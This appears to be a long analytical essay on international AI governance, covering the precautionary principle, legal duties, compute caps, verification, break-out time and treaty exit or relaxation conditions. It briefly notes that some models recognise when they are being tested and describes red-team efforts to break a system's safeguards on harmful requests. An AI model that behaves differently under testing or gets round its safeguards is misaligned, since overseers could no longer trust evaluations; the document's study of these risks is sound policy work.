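*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four colleagues, is the best-known attempt to justify a near-total ban on genetically modified crops. They distinguish local harm from ruin, which spreads through a whole system and can't be reversed. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm, which they think includes the risks of small-scale nuclear power. They think modified crops threaten ruin because living things reproduce, spread and depend on each other, and because farmers everywhere plant the same few varieties.

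Their main argument is about repetition. If an activity carries a chance p of ruin each time, the chance of ruin after n rounds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which gets closer and closer to certainty as n grows. A risk of one in 10,000 a year comes to about 10 per cent over a thousand years and 63 per cent over ten thousand. As Stefánsson also found, risks that look acceptable one at a time can add up. No benefit can compensate for eventual ruin, since nobody is left to enjoy it.

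The mathematics is right, but it assumes that the risk stays the same. If the yearly risk starts at one in 10,000 and halves every year, the total can never exceed about two in 10,000. Experience with a technology could well reduce the risk in this way by showing which uses are safe. Taleb and his colleagues would answer that a long run without disaster is weak evidence about a fat-tailed risk. That is a fair warning, but it gives no reason to think that p is above zero, or that it is higher for modified crops than for other new ones. Breeders also create new varieties by exposing seeds to radiation, which alters genes at random. The National Academies committee recommended regulating crops by their traits instead of the method that produced them, which undermines the case for treating all modified crops as one dangerous class.

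The argument is stronger when people know how the harm would spread. In January 2020, Taleb and two of his co-authors, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, applied the same reasoning to the new coronavirus and called for early restrictions on travel. The virus did not ruin humanity, but they were right that it would spread through a highly connected world and that waiting for reliable estimates would be harmful.

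In some respects, the ruin argument applies better to AI than to modified crops. Developers can copy a model in minutes, many critical systems might depend on the same one, and companies keep building more capable generations. If each generation carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction, 50 of them would carry a risk of about 39 per cent. But if safety research cut the risk by a tenth with each generation, the total would never exceed about 9.5 per cent, however many generations followed. The ruin argument therefore supports holding back until the risk is falling fast enough, and it supports a permanent ban only if the risk can't be made to fall. As with other arguments for precaution, anyone making it must also account for ways the ban itself could lead to ruin.

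### Why the lack of a disaster doesn't settle the matter

A decision should be judged by what people could have known when they made it. A person who insures a house that never burns down has not necessarily made a mistake. Likewise, the fact that modified crops turned out to be safe does not show that the precautions were irrational.

Suppose regulators in 2000 had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that modified crops were seriously harmful, and an 80 per cent chance that any such harm would show up within 20 years. After 20 years without harm, the chance that the crops are dangerous falls to

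(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9),

or about 2 per cent. A cheap precaution could have been reasonable at 10 per cent and unreasonable at 2 per cent. The record is therefore a much better argument against keeping the strictest rules today than against adopting moderate ones in 2000. Whether 10 per cent was a sensible estimate in 2000 is a separate question, and critics of the European rules would say that it was far too high.

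Farmers in the Americas planted the crops on a huge scale and people there ate them for decades, so cautious countries could learn from what happened there. For this technology, that weakens the argument, which defenders sometimes add, that the crops might have done harm if governments had been less careful.

Nobody could learn about loss of control in the same way, because a global catastrophe caused by one country's AI would also harm the countries that had been cautious. This is a reason to be stricter about AI than the world needed to be about maize. It is also a reason to expect that a precautionary limit on AI would be harder to lift, because no country could safely go without the limit to provide a comparison.

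### Gene drives

The parties to the biodiversity convention later had a chance to take much stronger precautions with gene drives, which better fit the description of ruin. A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes on to nearly all its offspring instead of about half. It can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. A drive could also cross borders on its own, and nobody knows how to recall one reliably.

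In 2016, more than 160 civil society groups asked the parties for a moratorium, and the parties refused. In 2018, after another campaign, they agreed that countries should take a precautionary approach and consider releasing such organisms only after a case-by-case risk assessment, with safeguards in place. They also called for the consent, where appropriate, of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. Several African governments opposed a ban. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them African children, so these governments did not think they could easily give up the benefits.

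The convention's parties had recommended halting other activities, such as field tests of crops with sterile seeds (in 2000) and most geoengineering (in 2010), when few governments expected large benefits from them soon. With gene drives, the treaties called for precaution, the technology was irreversible and the science was uncertain, but the parties still would not adopt a moratorium. A precaution clause in an AI treaty would be just as unlikely to produce limits if governments badly wanted the benefits they would have to give up.

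### Does the law already demand precaution on AI?

Some lawyers think that states don't need a new treaty to have a duty to act on AI. Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden make this case in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI might cause human extinction, and scientists disagree about whether it could.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so it binds states that have no treaty on the subject.
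3. The principle covers dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
4. It obliges states to act and does not merely permit them to.
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave threats, even uncertain ones, and even when private companies create them.

They conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. The first premise is reasonable under the lenient tests of credibility. The other premises depend on what has been said by courts, which have been cautious.

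The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a World Trade Organization (WTO) case against Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops. In 2006, a WTO panel found that Europe had caused undue delay, but it did not decide whether the crops were safe. The panel declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol because the three complaining countries were not parties to it. It also declined to decide whether precaution was a principle of general international law, and observed that no international court had yet ruled authoritatively that it was.

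Other tribunals have since become more sympathetic. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend towards" making precaution part of customary law, which binds states even if they have signed no treaty. In 2024, the tribunal advised that states "must apply the precautionary approach" to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. The panel's doubts are therefore somewhat out of date on the environment. But the 2011 chamber did not find that precaution was already customary law, and the 2024 opinion interpreted a treaty on the sea.

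The premise that precaution applies beyond the environment looks like the weakest. In a 1998 dispute about hormones in beef, the WTO's Appellate Body said that precaution still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden answer that states have used the principle in agreements on chemicals, food safety and biotechnology, and that European Union courts apply it to health and consumer safety. But those rules bind only the states that accepted them. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden also point out that the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns, so it would be odd to protect people from polluted rivers and not from extinction. That is a good reason to extend the law, but it doesn't show that states have already done so.

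Precaution can require a state to act or only permit it to. The best support for a duty is the 2011 opinion on states that sponsor seabed mining companies. The chamber held that such a state must act when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the science is insufficient. If the same standard applied to AI, the public warnings and incidents of 2026 would probably meet it. In other rulings, precaution is more a defense for governments that choose to act. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body said in 2001 that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted imports of AI systems because of extinction risk could use that argument.

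The article goes further, suggesting that developers should have to fully understand their products' potential harms before selling them, but it concedes that reversing the burden of proof lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice rejected such a reversal in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. Taken literally, the requirement of full understanding would also keep every current frontier model off the market.

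Under human rights law, the right to life requires governments to protect people even from dangers that they didn't create. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to natural disasters and to dangerous sites such as rubbish tips. The United Nations Human Rights Committee says that the duty covers "reasonably foreseeable" threats, which need not be imminent. But in cases about threats to particular people, the European Court has required a "real and immediate risk". In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a case brought by islanders threatened by rising seas, the committee found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islands. A government accused of neglecting AI risk could also argue that there was still time to act, and could keep arguing this until it was too late.

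Finding a court is also a problem. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* presents the many human rights bodies as an advantage over other parts of international law, where it may be hard to find a tribunal with jurisdiction. But these bodies help least with China and the United States, the states that matter most. China has never ratified the main global treaty protecting the right to life, and the United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the treaty's committee. The article replies that the right to life is also customary law, but that does not give any court jurisdiction to enforce it.

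Even if all five premises hold, they support only modest obligations. States would have to assess the risk and set up a system of laws, licences and supervision, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden don't specify what the rules should be. A government could argue that licensing its own laboratories was enough. To support a duty to cooperate, they cite a 2001 order requiring Britain and Ireland, on grounds of "prudence and caution", to exchange information about a nuclear plant and devise ways to deal with its risks. A similar duty might oblige the AI powers to talk to each other, but not to accept a cap on training compute.

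The existing treaty closest to the subject, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, has a similar limit. It was the first binding international treaty on AI's risks. It requires each party to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but it doesn't specifically address extinction.

A less ambitious argument relies not on precaution but on states' long-standing duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that this duty protects the environment and binds every state. A University of Auckland commentary notes that this includes the United States, even after it left the Paris Agreement. According to Columbia Law School commentary, whether a state has taken enough care is judged objectively, and the state can't simply decide for itself.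 An article in Just Security says that international law "arguably" imposes a comparable duty on states that allow AI agents to be developed on their territory. This duty seems a sounder basis for binding commitments than a general principle of precaution, but it is easiest to enforce after harm has occurred, and enforcement would be useless after extinction.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat technology leaders' warnings about AI as a demand for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser from 2009 to 2013, so he knows how reluctantly governments accept new obligations. The warnings may also matter in court. Many of the duties described above depend on what a government knew or should have known, and it is hard to plead ignorance of a danger that the heads of the companies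 have described in public. But a judge who accepted this argument would still have no numerical limit to enforce, so states that want a limit on training compute, with inspections and penalties, will have to negotiate one.

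## What an AI treaty could limit and verify

Negotiators have to write any limit on AI in terms that an inspector could check. Governments could disagree about whether a given model breached a ban on "dangerous AI", even though such a ban names the right target. Limiting the size of training runs is much clearer but may miss the danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving compliance with such a rule does not show that the rule addresses the risk.

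A treaty could limit at least five things:

| Object | What inspectors would measure | How well it tracks danger | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Loosely | Within a few years, perhaps sooner |
| Chips and data centres | Number and location of chips | Loosely | Counts last, but size limits age with the compute cap |
| Research | What people and AI systems work on | Indirectly | When AI can do the research unaided |
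| Capabilities | Results of tests | Closely, if the tests are good | When models outgrow or recognise the tests |
| Deployment | Which models run, and for what | Closely for misuse, less so for loss of control | When dangerous models run on small machines |

### How a compute cap ages

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The cap is lower than the total for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much training computation would produce a dangerous model.

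Compute is an attractive target for limits because developers choose the size of a training run in advance, so a limit can stop a dangerous model from being trained. But developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives a range of 2 to 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a factor of about 3.2 for the cost of running models, after removing the effect of better hardware. The low end of Barnett's range therefore seems more likely, although efficiency could improve faster as AI does more of the research.

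If the yearly factor is f, a run at the cap is worth f^t times as much after t years.

| Yearly factor | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after three years, in today's operations | Time until 10²² achieves what 10²⁴ does today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 years |
| 60 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 years |

After the time in the last column, a developer could match today's largest permitted models without asking for approval.

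A trained model can also do better by computing for longer on each question, which a cap on training doesn't count. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson offer a rule of thumb that ten times more compute at the time of use is worth roughly 10 to 100 times more in training. (*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simpler version, in which doubling one makes up for halving the other.) Combined with three years of threefold annual gains, that would make a model at the cap equivalent to one trained today with 270 to 2,700 times as much compute. The substitution presumably stops working at some point, since a weak model can't solve every problem by working on it for longer.

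In the earlier example of cheating, AI became dangerous somewhere between the cap and 1,000 times the cap. A developer who never broke the rule would cross that range in about six years with threefold yearly gains, or in less than two years with sixtyfold yearly gains.

### Chips and research

Inspectors can count chips, and very few companies make the advanced ones. The draft treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency tripled every year, after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about eight weeks, so the limit on cluster size would have to shrink along with the cap.

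A limit on chips also restrains the training of models much better than their use. Barnett estimates that a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but could then run on a few. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, though the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly. He thinks governments would struggle to track down chips once they had spread widely.

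Limits on research are meant to keep the compute cap from becoming outdated. They are the hardest of the five limits to define, because no measurable quantity separates forbidden research from permitted research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) does not settle that boundary and considers only how governments could verify compliance. About half of the innovations behind two leading open models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so developers also need larger tests, which are easier to detect.

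Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 per cent would reduce a threefold yearly gain to a gain of 12 per cent, and crossing the thousandfold range would take about 63 years instead of six. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the most committed researchers would be the last to stop and AI systems could replace some of those who did. AI systems are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

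### Capabilities and deployment

A limit on capabilities would most directly address the dangers people fear. It might forbid any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, however much compute went into it. But a test can show that a model has an ability and can't reliably show that it lacks one, and some models now recognise when they are being tested. Developers also can't test a model until they have at least partly trained it. If it fails, they can delete it, but Barnett notes that nobody yet knows how to prove to another state that no copy survives.

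Tests could still reveal whether a treaty's other limits work. If models keep improving while the parties are supposedly freezing compute and research, either a party is cheating or the limits don't restrict whatever is driving the improvement.

Rules on deployment would cover who may run a model and for what purpose. For example, states might allow wide use of a powerful model only after testing whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Such rules would do little about a model that causes harm in the laboratory before release. Once dangerous models exist, checking their use is also harder than checking training, because inspectors would have to monitor nearly every machine able to run one.

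Rules on military use are even harder to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Yet the American and Chinese presidents reached an understanding on a closely related subject in November 2026, agreeing that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has explained how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

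### Which checks are ready

The least technical verification methods are the most ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. In his 2026 catalogue of 28 mechanisms, Scher considers whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees easy to introduce. He suggests modelling the whistleblower programmes on the US financial regulator's, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

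Checking what chips are doing is much less advanced. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance alone. Three rely on people and could provide some assurance soon. The other three use features built into chips or devices attached to them, and a determined state could probably defeat these until engineers have done much more work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of attached device in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research.

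Some mechanisms are intrusive even if they work. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure workplaces without personal devices, international search warrants and sting operations. He warns that governments could abuse such powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate research.

Specialists seem to disagree about whether anyone could verify a limit today. Harack and colleagues say that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon. But they assume strong political will and would give inspectors more access where technology is lacking, while Harack and colleagues want methods that protect military and commercial secrets. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their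 AI chips and let rivals confirm it, though they would lose the chips' economic benefits. Governments could therefore have a verified pause now if they were frightened enough to accept intrusive inspections or a shutdown, but otherwise they would have to wait for better tools.

### Break-out time

How quickly inspectors must detect a violation depends on break-out time, the time a violator would need to gain a decisive lead. If break-out takes three years, inspectors who detect the violation after one year leave the other side two years to respond, but if it takes six months, the violator will already have the lead by then.

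Break-out time can shrink even when every country obeys the treaty. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a country six months behind a leader that has stopped. The follower would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and the total doubles every six months. The follower would therefore catch up in 8.6 months if it started cheating a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years. A treaty that also restricted new chips would slow this decline.

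If inspectors uncover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they do so within w months is

1 − e^(−mw).

With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a country gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time, so a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. The monitoring needed to achieve that chance costs more as the time available shrinks, and after about 19 months the cost exceeds what either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

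Those dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. With risks closer to those in the rest of the model, the agreement holds only between about the sixth and tenth months. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is enough to be decisive, and it leaves out the risk that inspections expose military secrets.

Deterring a government that weighs the risks and benefits of cheating is also much easier than stopping one that has already decided to cheat. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a government determined to cheat would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which even at the start of the pause would cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating. A government that joined because it feared extinction would probably want the stronger protection. Deterrence also takes more monitoring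 when the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### Counting chemicals

CFCs were easier to limit by treaty than AI would be, because a tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage whoever makes it and whenever they do so. A limit in tonnes therefore stays meaningful. If each tonne had become three times as destructive every year, the added damage would have offset the ozone treaty's original 50 per cent cut in about eight months. Counting chips also shows only what a country could do, since the same chips can run existing models for customers one week and train a new model the next.

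The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison because many of the chemicals it covers have peaceful uses. Its parties declare relevant activities and give inspectors access to records and staff. Any party can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher proposes similar inspections for AI, but notes that no country has ever demanded one under the convention. No country did so even after the convention's own investigators concluded that Syria had kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. States may hesitate to use a strong inspection power if making the accusation would harm them politically.

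### Should verification or commitment come first?

People who call binding limits premature have good evidence about the present. The least intrusive checks are not ready, and nobody knows where to set a compute cap. A cap could also be outdated by the time it took effect. If governments fixed the number at the start of three years of talks, threefold yearly gains would make it 27 times weaker than they intended. They can also cite the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles helped make that treaty possible.

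Others reply that verification takes years to build and that nobody will build it without expecting an agreement. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and suggests that inspectors could begin by auditing the jobs that use the most compute. Slow progress on verification tools since 2024 is only weak evidence for this side, because it could mean either that nobody wants the tools or that they are hard to make.

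Confidential computing lets one party run agreed code on another's private data and see only the result. Companies developed it to protect commercial data, and leading AI chips already support it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined, and thinks such methods could work at scale today for commercial models. But he doubts that they would withstand a serious effort by the United States or China to break them. Companies have some reason to pay for that level of protection, but a treaty between great powers would need it, so governments would probably have to fund much of the work.

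The history of nuclear testing suggests that governments can build verification systems before a limit binds them. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, yet its signatories built most of a worldwide monitoring network, which has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. However, they adopted the treaty before building the network, which supports the view that governments build verification systems when they expect an agreement.

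A state can therefore bind itself to build verification without accepting a cap. It could promise to register its chips, admit inspectors to count them, and help pay for monitoring devices and a data centre that both sides trust. Barnett recommends several measures of this kind and says they do not amount to a halt. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two countries agreed to that dialogue, and to a channel for reporting incidents, in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Researchers from both countries have begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad safety goals into claims that each side can check, and call for research that both sides can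 trust.

The worked choice shows roughly what an early start is worth. As before, suppose that each year without a limit carries a 10 per cent chance of making catastrophe unavoidable if AI is dangerous, and that governments learn after two years whether it is. Verification takes five years to build, and nobody will accept a limit without it. If governments start building only when they learn of the danger, the limit arrives in year seven and the chance that it comes too late is 52 per cent. If they start now, it arrives in year five and the chance is 41 per cent. The early start raises the value of waiting from 39 to 51, before subtracting the cost of the programme.

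Some of the drawbacks of verification are political. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Anyone who opposes a cap also has a reason to oppose the tools that would make one possible. Good measurement does not restrain anyone by itself. The 1992 climate convention required countries to report their emissions, and they did, but emissions kept rising.

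## Treaties that can be tightened, relaxed or left

A government that might accept limits on AI, but fears it would regret them, can seek a treaty whose terms can change. States have written such treaties for decades because, when they sign an agreement, they seldom know how it will turn out. They can leave the limits to later protocols, set an expiry date, allow temporary exceptions or let parties withdraw.

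### Room for second thoughts

A framework convention, like the Vienna Convention on ozone, lets states add limits later through protocols, but each protocol is a new treaty that they must ratify. The Montreal Protocol has a faster method for chemicals already on its list. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten a limit, and the change binds every party without another ratification. Because a compute cap gets weaker every year unless it is lowered, an AI treaty would need a similar method.

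A treaty can also expire unless its parties renew it. In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos explained why states often want this. They may expect a treaty to benefit everyone on average without knowing who will gain most. If it runs for a fixed term, they can see how the gains are divided and then renegotiate. The term has to be long enough for them to learn this, and renegotiating takes effort, so a shorter term isn't always better.

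Her main example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany, among others, were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons forever before they had seen how the treaty worked. The negotiators settled on 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty. For example, world trade rules let a country raise tariffs for a time if a surge of imports threatens to seriously injure one of its industries, though it may have to compensate its trading partners. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that the penalty for using them is high enough to deter routine use but low enough that countries will use them when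 they need to.

Suppose that a government's political gain from breaking a trade deal in a given year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that its partner loses 8 when it does so. If the government loses only 2 by using the deal's escape clause, it will use the clause in four years out of five, usually doing more harm than good. If it loses 8, it will use the clause in one year out of five, and only when it gains more than its partner loses. If it loses 10, it will never use the clause, and in a year of extreme pressure it may abandon the deal altogether.

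Escape clauses suit tariffs better than AI. A government that raises a tariff under an escape clause can lower it again a year later, but a model trained during a year's exemption still exists afterwards. An AI treaty could allow a narrower exception, such as one supervised training run to help with a pandemic, with inspectors controlling the finished model.

Most arms treaties let a party withdraw after a period of notice. This makes joining less risky but makes the other parties' promises less reliable. Suppose that staying out of an AI treaty is worth 0 to a state and belonging to one that holds is worth 40. The state sees a 20 per cent chance that the treaty will prove disastrous for it, for instance because a country outside is about to overtake it. If the state could not leave, that outcome would be worth −200, so joining would be worth −8 on average and the state would stay out. If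 it could leave in time to limit the damage to −20, joining would be worth 28 on average.

But its main rival can leave too. If the rival has a 20 per cent chance of leaving, and its exit would put the state at −50, joining is worth about 14. If leaving is so easy that the chance rises to 50 per cent, joining is worth −8, the same as with no right to leave.

### A halt with no end date

Of the AI proposals, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives countries the least room to reconsider. It would cap training compute and set up a technical body that could tighten the detailed rules as AI develops. An executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, could veto the body's changes. The council would hold a review conference every three years, and any amendment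 would need its consensus.

The treaty would have no end date. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still be subject to enforcement if it worked on superintelligence. These conditions make withdrawal much less useful as insurance, and they would give a state that fears being trapped a good reason not to join.

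Enforcement would begin with complaints, which the accused state would have to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. The council could then demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, parties could sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy data centres by military force, even in countries that had never joined. Any such action would have to be proportionate and stop once the threat was gone. The parties would promise not to retaliate for it.

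The drafters argue that stating this openly strengthens deterrence. That may be true for a small country. But a nuclear power would be unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate after an attack on its data centres, and a country outside the treaty would never have made such a promise. The draft also appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would doubt that training a model is one.

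The two leading powers, the United States and China, would also be hard to police. A challenge inspection requires the council's consensus, and the inspection article makes no exception for a council member under suspicion, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, the draft gives both countries all the information that the technical body collects and lets each run its own verification programme.

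The drafters suggest that the halt might end once alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project would also have to be in place. The duration article contains none of these conditions, so the council would have to agree to end the halt. The drafters prefer a long halt because a pause of, say, five years might not be enough, and leaders could still shorten a long one if they decided it was unnecessary.

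The institute does not expect governments to accept all this at once, so it outlines six stages, which it describes as hypothetical and not as a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and early research on verification. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs in advance. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways to check them. The full treaty would come only in the fourth stage, followed by work on making superintelligence safe and, finally, its cautious development. The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but they have not agreed to notify each other of training runs.

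### A pause that depends on a test

A less restrictive treaty would let development continue until someone found a danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty of this kind. Government AI safety institutes would periodically examine models during development if their training compute exceeded a threshold, which the paper leaves for later research to set. If an institute found an unacceptable risk of misuse or loss of control, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Developers would also face audits of their security and management, and cloud companies would have to report how much compute their customers used.

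States would give up little under the conditional treaty if AI proved benign, and those that disagree about the danger could all sign it. But the treaty depends on tests that cannot yet show that a system is safe, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that some tests require such deep access and high security clearance that an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. The American institute would then judge American models and a Chinese body Chinese ones, and each would face pressure to pass its own country's companies.

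The default matters most when a test is inconclusive. Under the conditional treaty, the developer would presumably carry on, whereas under the institute's halt it would need a reason to start. In the worked choice, the loss is 1,030 from allowing a dangerous model and 60 from blocking a benign one. An inconclusive result should therefore stop development if the remaining chance of danger is above about 5.5 per cent, the same break-even figure as for the original treaty. If blocking a benign model only delays its benefits, for a loss of 20, the figure falls to about 2 per cent.

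The treaty's drafters could change the default for cases where the risk is uncertain and keep the rest of the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues already allow institutes to ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. If the treaty required one before a large training run could continue, a developer that couldn't show the risk was low enough would have to stop.

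### Deciding when a limit should end

Most work on AI treaties focuses on the limits, with little on lifting them. Finke (2026) addresses lifting them in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap training compute, that some countries stay outside the agreement, and that no party can remotely shut down another's chips. A relaxation condition is one that raises the cap once it is met. Raising the cap far enough would amount to ending the treaty.

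Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly set rules for a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

| Treaty | Term | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
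| NPT (1968) | 25 years, now indefinite | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Indefinite | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Indefinite | 3 months | Nobody left, but Russia admitted a violation |
| START, on nuclear arms (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | 6 months | It expired, as has its successor, New START |
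| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Indefinite | 1 year, after the first four years | Nobody left |

(Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty's text requires three.)

These cases give little evidence that strict exit rules can keep a determined state in a treaty. North Korea had suspended an earlier withdrawal from the NPT one day before it was due to take effect, and in 2003 it claimed that one more day's notice was enough. Many states still don't accept that it left. The biological weapons case suggests that a government may also stay in a treaty and cheat.

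A treaty with no exit clause isn't necessarily permanent either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all the parties can agree to end it, and one party can sometimes leave because circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks this second rule might apply if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But courts interpret the rule narrowly. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to leave a treaty on building dams on the Danube.

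Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria, which he ranks in order of importance. A condition should accurately reflect whether the danger has passed, preserve states' sovereignty, be easy to verify and have a good precedent. He does not rank the conditions themselves but grades them on each criterion:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
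| None: the limit has no end | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time passes | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| States create a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
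| A later agreement sets the condition | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy, but nobody has worked out how to measure it. A treaty could require that a capable model resist determined attempts to make it produce harmful output before limits are relaxed. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none found a way to defeat its safeguards on all ten harmful requests. In a later open challenge, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too soon.

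The other conditions can be manipulated. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an AI incident on purpose, and if a global project needed a particular country to take part, that country could keep the treaty in force by refusing. If developers expect a fixed term to end without renewal, they can spend the last years preparing to train much larger models.

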